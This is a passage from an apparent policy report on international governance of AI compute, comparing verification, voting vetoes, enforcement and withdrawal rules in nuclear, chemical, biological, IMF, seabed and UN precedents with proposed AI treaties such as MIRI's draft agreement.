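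Nobody has tested any of this, because no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Even bitter disputes between veto states have not led to one. Britain and four other European countries concluded in February 2026 that a rare toxin had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* the following month, Britain demanded that Russia answer written questions under Article IX. Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals at the front, but it asked for technical assistance under a different article, according to *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*, a 24 November 2026 report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

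The rules give an accuser several reasons to hesitate. It must explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. The accused has up to five days after the first warning before it must let inspectors into the site. If they find nothing, the accused can present their report as proof of innocence, and it can request an inspection in return. Some American officials and analysts have worried that a right nobody uses will lose its power to deter. The threat may equally have kept some governments in compliance, but with no inspections on record, we cannot tell whether it has. The convention is good evidence that veto states will agree to surprise inspections, but very little evidence of whether they would let the inspectors in.

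### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but did not provide for inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol for checking compliance. Under the protocol, governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received visits there, and faced investigations if another member suspected a violation. In the spring of 2001, the chairman of the talks circulated a compromise text.

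On 25 July 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even if it were redrafted. He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, while its visits and declarations would put confidential business information and American research on defence against germ attacks at risk. The United States also worried that other countries would use the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment. The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

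The argument about verification has a sound technical basis. A factory uses much the same fermenters for vaccines as it would for anthrax, a weapons programme can be small, and staff can sterilise the equipment before visitors arrive. Mahley's other main argument is consistent with this one, because inspections could easily miss a hidden programme and still show a rival how a company grows its cultures. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the protocol offered a low chance of detection and high exposure.

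The stated reasons were probably not the only ones. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against a protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. American agencies were also running secret biodefence projects, which journalists revealed in September 2001. Full declarations might have exposed these projects, and other governments might have struggled to tell some of them from weapons work.

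### Why the answers differed

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical convention | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the weapon still matter to the veto states? | Yes, and they kept it | Much less than before | The United States had given it up in 1969 |
| Did American industry back the deal? | Companies accepted limited inspections | The chemical industry did | The pharmaceutical industry did not |
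| Could governments shield secrets? | Yes, by leaving sites off the list | Largely, through managed access | Not well enough, in Washington's view |
| Did rivals have equal duties? | Roughly, among the five only | Yes | Yes |

Great powers do not always accept inspection once they no longer want a weapon. The United States did accept it for chemical weapons. A 1985 law had already ordered the American army to destroy most of its chemical stockpile, and in 1991 President Bush promised to give up chemical weapons entirely under a treaty, even for retaliation. But the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol more than thirty years after renouncing those weapons. Equal treatment of rivals does not explain the difference either, since both agreements would have bound Russia and China on the same terms as the United States.

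Industry's interests better explain why the United States accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention but refused the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The main American chemical association campaigned for the chemical convention, partly because countries that joined would stop trading certain chemicals with those that didn't, and American companies would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. The biological protocol contained no comparable penalty, and drug companies had more to lose from an inspector who understood their processes.

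The ability to shield secrets best fits the pattern. An instrument can detect a nerve agent in a sample without revealing anything else about the factory. Biology had no equivalent test, because the presence of a dangerous microbe may mean only that someone is developing a vaccine. In all three cases, the United States accepted inspectors only as far as it could keep them away from what it most wanted to hide. Three cases cannot prove a rule, though, and the politics had also changed between the chemical convention, which the Clinton administration secured, and the protocol, which a more sceptical administration rejected.

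### A nuclear bargain for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would both spread the benefits of AI and monitor whether developers meet the safety standards it sets. Governments would build it up gradually. National AI safety institutes would test models and compare methods, and international summits would turn the results into common standards. Inspections of data centres would come last, beginning with trials. Belfield expects this to be slow, since the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model inspection agreement.

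A Secure Chips Agreement would have the same role as the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that failed the agency's checks. Companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a country could not escape the ban for long by stockpiling. A basic register could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

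Critics of the nuclear comparison have argued that governments do not agree on AI's dangers. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce the missing evidence. It is also unclear what members would gain from an agency for AI. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Carl Robichaud of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy says most countries value the IAEA for its help with things like radiotherapy and power plants. In 2023 he saw no clear reason why AI's benefits would fail to spread without a similar agency.

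The more serious objection is that nuclear terms would exempt most of the world's AI compute. The United States and China account for about 82 per cent of the supply since 2022. If both had only voluntary-offer safeguards, the authority would have full inspection rights over 18 per cent at most, and less once France, Russia and the United Kingdom claimed the same treatment. The NPT could work despite its exemption because its main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Similar terms for AI might keep dangerous systems from spreading to new countries, but they would barely limit the companies most likely to build one first.

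Belfield does not propose this exemption. Member governments would regulate their own developers, and the agency would in time audit the largest data centres, including American ones. But the agency's sanction for refusing an audit is to cut off advanced chips, and it could hardly use that against the United States, whose companies design them. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage. The United States would then be opening its data centres without any right to inspect Chinese ones, which is a worse deal than it was offered under either the nuclear or the chemical treaty.

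Governments would also find it hard to draw up a list of civilian data centres. Most American commercial power reactors could go on the nuclear list because they usually do no military work, but a single AI campus can serve a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency at the same time. If a compute agreement copied Article 34, a government could remove a campus from the list because of a new defence contract, and companies might seek such contracts to avoid inspections. The exclusion for "direct national security significance" could soon cover nearly every important site.

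A voluntary list would still have some use as a first step. The veto states could each offer one or two large data centres where engineers from the other side could test monitoring equipment, much as inspectors learned to work in the centrifuge halls at Portsmouth. But it could become permanent. The American nuclear agreement has been in force for almost 46 years, and the US government still decides which sites are on the list.

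### A chemical bargain for AI

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is closer to the chemical model, because it would bind the United States and China equally. It includes challenge inspections as one way to find hidden chips, but it would otherwise be much more intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, whereas a chemical inspection team leaves after 84 hours.

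The veto states would also be giving up something they still want. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that history offers no example of major powers limiting a technology they thought very important for their security and had no military substitute for. The chemical convention fits this pattern, since nuclear and conventional weapons could do whatever a great power might once have wanted from nerve gas. The 1922 naval treaty also fits, since it left navies free to build cruisers and aircraft. Governments that expect AI to improve their intelligence services, weapons and economies all at once may see no substitute for it. But Trager's observation rests on few cases, and most of those technologies did not threaten to ruin the country that owned them. A government that believed AI might do so would weigh limits on it differently.

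Challenge inspections would work well for finding secret chip clusters but badly for another part of a compute agreement. If China suspected a secret cluster of 20,000 chips in Nevada, the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable would give the American government about five days before inspectors entered. It would struggle to remove thousands of heavy servers in that time, especially as a team at the gate would be monitoring the lorries for much of it. Even if it succeeded, the power lines and cooling plant would remain.

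A forbidden training run would be easier to hide than nerve agent production. Nerve agents can leave traces in concrete and soil long after production stops, but chips keep no trace of past computations. Operators could stop the run within minutes, erase the records and load a permitted program. Under the chemical rules, which exempt people and private cars leaving the site from searches, they could also carry the finished model out on a disk. Inspectors could reconstruct what the chips had done only if tamper-resistant equipment had been recording it before anyone became suspicious. A compute treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on routine monitoring to detect forbidden training, and use challenge inspections to look for unmonitored chips.

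Managed access would need a similar change. A chemical plant can protect its secrets by covering screens and logging off computers, because inspectors can still check the chemicals. In a data centre, inspectors need to check the computers themselves. The closest equivalent to a chemical test would be a sealed processor of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose. Until engineers have built one that both sides trust, AI compute will resemble the biological case more than the chemical one.

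Industry support for international controls on AI has so far been mixed. OpenAI called for "something like" an IAEA for AI in 2023, while the American chip industry has resisted location checks on chips. The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out carried a trade penalty. An equivalent penalty for AI would need the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines, and Taiwan to withhold finished chips, from non-members, including American companies if the United States stayed out. Both rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to threaten it with such a penalty.

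If the United States did sign a compute treaty with equal duties, Congress would probably want the President to have the same power to refuse inspections as under the chemical weapons law. China would then demand that power too. Each government could accept such a treaty with little fear for its secrets, but either could keep inspectors out of the building the other most wanted to see.

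## Voting rules that keep a veto inside the authority

A government that wins good terms on inspection can lose them later if other members can outvote it. An authority over AI compute would have to revise its rules often, since any FLOP threshold soon goes out of date. Before signing, a veto state would want a guarantee of some control over those revisions. Other organisations have met this demand with voting rules that let the strongest members block the decisions they care about most.

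### The American share of the Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights members' votes mostly by quota, the share of the Fund's money each member provides. It calculates quotas from the size, openness and variability of each economy and from its reserves. In 2019 the United States had 16.52 per cent of the votes, and any change in quotas needed 85 per cent, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). The United States could therefore block a change even if all the other members, with 83.48 per cent between them, voted for it.

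Amending the Fund's charter also takes 85 per cent of the votes, plus the acceptance of three fifths of the members. Any member with more than 15 per cent of the votes could block these decisions, but only the United States has that large a share. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* puts the combined share of Brazil, China, India and Russia at 13.7 per cent, even after the reforms it examines. The charter originally required 80 per cent for an amendment. Members raised this to 85 in the 1970s, when the American share was slipping towards 20 per cent.

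Most other decisions, including ordinary loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. The United States therefore needs allies to block a loan, but it can block a change in the Fund's structure on its own by not voting for it.

The United States held up a reform of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for five years. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to increase quotas and shift votes towards large developing economies. American law requires Congress to authorise any change in the country's own quota, and Congress had not done so by April 2015, when the Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that most members had approved the reform and that American support would be enough to complete it. The reform took effect in January 2016. By then 149 members with 94.04 per cent of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the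 Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the United States, the total would have been about 77 per cent. The Obama administration had supported the reform throughout, so if a president negotiates a veto, Congress may use it against the president's wishes.

### If votes followed compute

Suppose an authority gave its members votes in proportion to their AI compute, and the United States had 70 per cent, China 16 per cent and all other members together 14 per cent. If decisions required an 85 per cent majority, the United States could block any decision, because the others would have only 30 per cent. China could too, because everyone else would have only 84 per cent. The remaining members could not block anything even if they all voted together, because the United States and China would have 86 per cent between them.

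If each of 150 members instead had one vote and decisions required a two-thirds majority, any 100 members could pass a decision and any 51 could block it. The United States would have 70 per cent of the compute but less than 1 per cent of the votes.

| Voting rule | Who can block a decision alone | Who can pass one without further support |
|---|---|---|
| By compute, simple majority | United States | United States |
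| By compute, two thirds | United States | United States |
| By compute, 85 per cent | United States, China | United States and China together |
| One vote per state, two thirds | Nobody | Any 100 members |
| 85 per cent of compute and two thirds of states | United States, China | United States and China with 98 others |

The last rule resembles the one for amending the IMF's charter. It keeps both vetoes and lets 51 smaller members stop the United States and China from jointly running the authority.

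China's veto in this example depends on one percentage point. On Epoch AI's lower figure of about 10 per cent for China, the United States and the other members would have 90 per cent and could outvote it. Outside estimates are too rough to show which figure is right, so the authority's first dispute might be over how to count the chips. China would also have a reason to install more chips, even though the authority is meant to limit AI compute. Negotiators could avoid both problems by fixing the shares when the treaty is signed, or by naming the states that can block a decision.

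Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Voting shares would be fixed in advance, with 52 per cent going to the United States. Most decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. The United States could block these decisions but would need at least five other founders to pass them.

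China would not be a founder, because the author presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. It could buy a stake later but would have no veto. If it kept training frontier models outside the project, it would lose AI-related trade with the members. These terms might well attract the United States, but China would have to give up its own frontier development to a project in which its main rival decided most questions.

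### The Seabed Authority

The United States has turned down even generous voting terms. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to control seabed mining beyond national waters. President Reagan refused to sign the convention. It would have required mining companies to share technology with the Authority's own mining enterprise and member states to finance that enterprise's first mine, and it would have allowed the Authority to limit production. A later review conference could also have amended the mining provisions, and its amendments would have bound every member, including those that had voted against them, once three quarters had ratified.

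Negotiators reopened these terms after the Cold War. The new agreement cancelled all four provisions and changed how the Authority's 36-member Council votes (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). It reserved a seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect, 16 November 1994. The United States would therefore get that seat if it joined, even if China's economy became larger.

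The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, most important decisions need support from two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one of four groups, called chambers, can block them. One chamber has four large consumers or importers of the minerals, another has four of the largest investors in seabed mining, a third has four major exporters, and the fourth is made up of developing states. The American seat is in the consumer chamber, so the United States would need two of the other three members to join it in blocking a decision.

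The 1994 agreement on seabed mining kept the consensus requirement wherever the original UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had one. Any single member of the International Seabed Authority's Council can therefore block new mining regulations or amendments to the mining provisions. But once the Authority's technical commission recommends an individual mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, votes against it. If the Council does nothing for 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

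The UN General Assembly adopted the *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Britain, which had also refused to sign in 1982, joined in 1997, and by then China, France and Russia were members. The United States signed the new agreement and took part provisionally until 1998, but the Senate has never approved it by the two-thirds majority that American law requires. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it. The United States can attend the Authority's meetings as an observer but has no vote.

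The United States lost little by staying out, because it had its own route to the same minerals. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters, and NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the industry's development. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that companies had since sought or obtained American rights in the main Pacific mining zone over an area about half as large as that covered by the Authority's contracts there. Some of the claims overlap.

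In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for an area of 65,000 square kilometres, and sister companies already hold parts of that area under contracts with the Authority. The company expects a decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority disputes the legal basis for American licences but cannot stop them.

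The revised voting rules thus helped to bring in Britain but not the United States, which could already get what it wanted from the seabed without joining. AI compute differs because the United States cannot get verified limits on Chinese training without a treaty, even though it can train its own models. If an American government valued those limits highly, a veto inside the authority might make membership acceptable. A government that saw little benefit in them would have no reason to join, even with a veto over everything.

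### A council of two

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI has the strongest internal vetoes of any detailed proposal for AI compute. It sets its limits by the number of operations used in training.

| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | A report beforehand with all code and data, use of approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
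| More than 10<sup>23</sup> spent on further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, though the authority could exempt uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The upper training limit is lower than the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities to match the training limits, because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would need permission to move chips.

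An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), might remain the only ones. The Council would act by consensus to set policy, approve challenge inspections, and adopt a budget funded by its members. It would also appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss that person early.

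The Director-General would run a Coalition Technical Body, whose divisions would track chips, check what they are used for, supervise restricted research, collect intelligence and test new models. This body could change the training limits and other technical definitions, but either Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change a training limit, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

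Other countries could join the agreement, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Only the Council could adopt an amendment, which would then apply to everyone. Scher and colleagues allow for other powerful states to join the Council, but each new member would also have a veto. If France, Russia and the United Kingdom joined, any of the five Council members could block a challenge inspection anywhere.

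The appointment rules make the Director-General less independent than the emergency powers suggest. Neither government alone could dismiss the Director-General, but either could refuse a second term. A Director-General who hoped for reappointment would therefore have a reason to avoid offending either government. If the two governments could not agree on a successor, the post might stay empty.

### The price of a blocked vote

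The harm a veto does depends on what happens when a vote fails. Under MIRI's draft, a training run between the two limits cannot start if either inspector refuses to approve it, so disagreement leads to restraint. But disagreement over lowering the limits leaves the old ones in place. The IMF could keep lending under its old quotas for five years, but a compute limit would weaken each year it stayed the same.

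Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall 243-fold (3<sup>5</sup>) in five years, about as long as Congress held up the IMF reform. If a dispute froze the limit for that long, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> when the treaty began. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, which should slow this down, but governments would find research harder to monitor than chips.

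The treaty could instead schedule yearly reductions in the limit, which would continue unless the Council agreed to stop them. Either government could then use its veto to keep the reductions going, and both would know the schedule before they signed. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the limit would become needlessly strict, and either government could refuse to relax it.

Removing the vetoes altogether would make the authority faster and probably much smaller. An authority without the United States would cover less than a third of the world's AI compute. A slow authority that included both the United States and China would be more useful, provided its starting limits were strict enough to matter even if they never changed.

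### Rules, inspections and findings

A state with a veto could give up some of its blocking power and keep the rest. For example, it could keep a veto over new rules but give up the power to block an inspection or a finding that someone has broken the agreement.

The veto over new rules is the hardest to give up, because a government cannot know when it signs what a future majority will want. A majority could lower the training limit far enough to close a large part of the American AI industry, or write new rules aimed mainly at Chinese chip factories. The 1982 seabed convention's review conference created this open-ended risk, and the 1994 negotiators removed it. The IMF and the revised Seabed Authority both protect their strongest members much more against changes to the basic rules than against everyday decisions.

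Inspections also carry a serious risk, but a treaty can limit it in advance. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and both the accuser and the accused must have approved the inspectors. The host would have 24 hours to open the site. The draft still requires the Council's consensus before an inspection can begin, so if the United States suspected a hidden data centre in Inner Mongolia, it would need China's vote to look inside. Only monitoring at declared sites would continue without such a vote.

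The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection and excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote. A council of two governments cannot copy that rule, because nobody would be left to vote. It could let each government demand inspections without a vote, up to the annual limit. A limit of 20 would prevent constant harassment, and rules on access could protect secrets inside the inspected building. Washington and Beijing could each give up the veto over inspections if the other did too, and both would gain a way to check their most serious suspicions.

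A state could most safely give up its veto over findings of fact, such as a report that inspectors found 5,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse. Blocking the report would not keep the information from a rival, because under MIRI's draft the technical body passes everything it learns to both the United States and China, and each also relies on its own intelligence agencies. The veto would mainly stop other countries from reading an official account, and they might take its use as a sign of guilt.

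Publishing facts is safe for the accused state only if penalties do not follow automatically. In MIRI's draft, a Council decision that a member has broken the agreement can lead to demands that it surrender chips, calls for sanctions, and a recommendation that other members take "protective actions", which can include military strikes. A veto state is unlikely to let a rival's vote expose it to these consequences. The treaty could separate publishing findings from deciding penalties. The technical body would publish what its inspectors found without asking anyone's permission, and the Council, where both vetoes would still apply, would decide how to respond.

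## Enforcement and withdrawal when the violator has a veto

Even if an authority can publish its findings without a vote, it needs someone to act on them. When a small country breaks a treaty, other governments can turn to the Security Council. They could do the same if the United States or China broke one, but the violator would veto any proposed penalty.

### How a complaint would proceed

Suppose an authority limits training runs, and its monitors find a two-week gap in the computing records of a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Most evidence of a breach would probably look like this if monitors relied on the kind of audit that Scher and Thiergart describe. China could reply that the chips had failed or were doing classified work, and the gap would be easier to explain away than a nerve agent in a soil sample.

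The authority's governing body would then decide whether the gap amounted to a breach. If the decision required China's consent, as it would under MIRI's draft, China could block the complaint. If a majority was enough, the body could find China in breach and refer the case to the Security Council, as the IAEA's board did with Iran on 9 September 2026.

China could not stop the Council from discussing the case, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop a discussion of the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to The Express Tribune (2026). If the Council voted only on recommending talks, China would have to abstain, though Russia could veto the recommendation on its behalf. China could veto any penalty, such as a ban on selling it chips.

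The veto can also protect an ally. The day after the IAEA's board referred Iran, Russia's ambassador told the Council that Russia would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). China could likewise block sanctions on a smaller country that hosted a secret Chinese data centre.

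### When a veto ends the monitoring

When a state vetoes penalties, the findings of a violation stay on record. But Russia has also used its veto to shut down the bodies that made such findings.

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian support, set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The inquiry blamed some of them on the Syrian government, Russia's ally. Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry on 24 October 2017 and another on 16 November. The next day Japan proposed extending it by 30 days and asking for a report on how its methods might change. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed the proposal, Bolivia also voted against it, and China abstained. The inquiry's mandate expired at midnight. Russia's ambassador said he could support an extension only if it corrected the inquiry's "fundamental flaws", according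 to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). The American ambassador said Russia was protecting Syria.

The other case concerned a panel of eight experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it again and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. The panel stopped work on 30 April (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*).

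Russia complained that the sanctions had no end date and that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The United States said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun, over the previous year, to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's ambassador, quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024), compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. The timing supports the American explanation. China also objected to sanctions with no end date but only abstained.

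Russia could end both bodies because their mandates expired unless the Council renewed them. The sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, so they survived. Russia could not lift them alone, because any other permanent member could veto their removal. Monitoring of AI compute would be safer if it also continued until the members voted to end it. It would also need secure funding. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could close the inspectorate by blocking its budget, unless the treaty kept the previous year's budget in force during a dispute.

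Other governments found substitutes for both bodies. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Russia's ambassador had called any such mechanism outside the Security Council "illegitimate", as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reported. For North Korea, the United States and ten partners formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN, as 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes. In its first report, the team accused both North Korea and Russia of flagrant violations.

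A similar substitute would be much weaker for AI compute. Outsiders can learn a lot about arms shipments from ship movements, photographs and captured weapons, but they would learn little about Chinese training runs if China expelled the monitors from its data centres.

### Snapback

Diplomats found a way round the veto in 2015, when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of the sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore included a procedure called snapback. The Council would vote on whether to continue the relief, so a veto would restore the sanctions.

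Any country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. If it failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. One permanent member could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The deal also had its own dispute procedure, which took up to 35 days, so the whole process was meant to last about 65 days.

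Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. On 19 September, only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for a draft to keep sanctions relief, which needed nine votes, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months also received only four votes. The three European governments hold that six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

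Russia's envoy told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia and China say that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. China also argues that the United States abandoned the deal first and that the Europeans skipped steps in the dispute procedure, according to Tabnak, an Iranian news site.

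A year later, the committee overseeing the restored sanctions had no chair and no experts. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to renew its expert panel (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The United States then announced plans for a monitoring body outside the UN. It also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft in late 2025 (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). Snapback restored the sanctions, at least in the view of Western states, without a vote that Russia or China could block. But it could not make either country apply them, and reviving the panel still required a vote they could veto.

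Russia and China accepted snapback when it was aimed at Iran, but a veto state would be unlikely to accept it against itself. Either the United States or China could accuse the other of cheating and then veto the continuation of sanctions relief, so an accusation alone would be enough to bring sanctions. Neither country has suspended UN sanctions to restore, so the Council would first have to adopt some, and the target could veto them.

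A version outside the Council is more plausible. The United States could relax some of its controls on chip exports to China as long as China complied, and China could relax its controls on rare earths in return. Each government could reimpose its own restrictions without anyone's approval. Both might agree to this, because neither would give up any power.

### The General Assembly

In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which the United States had promoted to get round Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. Under it, if a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can recommend that members take collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine Council members can vote to call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no veto applies to that vote.

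The procedure was used against two veto states in 1956, after Britain and France had attacked Egypt and vetoed the Council's attempts to stop the fighting. The Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, and British and French troops left within two months, though American pressure on Britain's currency probably did more than the vote to bring this about. In March 2022 the Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued fighting.

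"Uniting for Peace" is already in place, so it needs no new agreement from the veto states, and all five can tolerate it because the General Assembly can only recommend action. A large vote against the United States or China might make it easier for other governments to withhold chipmaking equipment or investment. But Britain gave way over Suez in 1956 largely because it depended on a stronger ally, and neither the United States nor China has one.

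### The other parties' own countermeasures

Governments can also respond to a breach without the UN. Under international law, an injured state may suspend some of its obligations to the violator if its response is proportionate and does not involve force. If one side seriously breaks a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it. Henry Wallace made a similar point about the Soviet veto in 1946.

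Veto states already accept this rule, so a compute treaty would not have to persuade them to. It is less certain that countermeasures would hurt them enough. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements and the United States to withdraw from them, and many foreigners have concluded that American power lets the United States withdraw with little consequence. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. MIRI's draft would allow military strikes as a last resort, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

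The strongest countermeasure would probably be to start training again. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of whether that threat would be enough. Suppose that staying in a working agreement is worth 1 to a state. If it cheats, the other side eventually notices and the race restarts. Cheating does not pay if

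**w(1 − r)q < 1**

Here w is the value of winning the race, r is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, and q is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state should cheat only if it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough. (Once r exceeds 1 − 1/w, cheating does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/w, which is correct only when w is 2.)

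The model treats the two sides as equals, which the United States and China are not. With w at 1.5, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would stay in the agreement only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent. A follower with a 30 per cent chance would stay even if there were no risk. The threat to restart the race would therefore restrain China more than the United States, unless American leaders took the danger very seriously.

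### Keys to each other's chips

All these responses come after a breach, when the violator can still refuse to stop. Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that would remove this choice. The sealed processors that measure what a chip does could also prevent it from running. Each chip would accept new operating rules only if several major states had signed them with secret digital keys. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock if no new set arrived. If a state broke the agreement, the others could stop its data centres within that time by refusing to sign.

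They could also do this to a state that had complied. One government might threaten to let everybody's chips lock unless it got what it wanted. A majority of the signatories could be allowed to extend the existing rules, but with only three signatories, any two could still threaten the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. In the worst case, a state that had learned to break the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and leave its rivals with no working machines.

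Aarne and Petrie expect the major states to demand to be signatories, because otherwise the other states could write rules against chips or models that mainly one country uses. Even as a signatory, the United States would be giving China the power to switch off most of the world's AI compute, including chips in everyday commercial use, in return for the same power over a far smaller share.

Washington might find the idea easier to accept if the keys covered only chips used for research and training. Other chips could fall back on a fixed list of permitted uses when their rules expired. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. The locks also wouldn't bind a state forever, because any country that could make its own AI chips could gradually leave by producing some without locks. No country today has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips,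 which would slow such an exit.

### The right to leave

Most arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The member has to give notice, usually of three to six months, and explain its reasons, but it alone decides whether they justify withdrawal. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a member can normally leave only with everyone's consent, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it.

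Finke surveyed the termination rules of arms control and environmental treaties. None provided for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt with how a single member could leave.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan, in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 (later reversed) and in 2003 |
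| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | United States, which left in 2002 |
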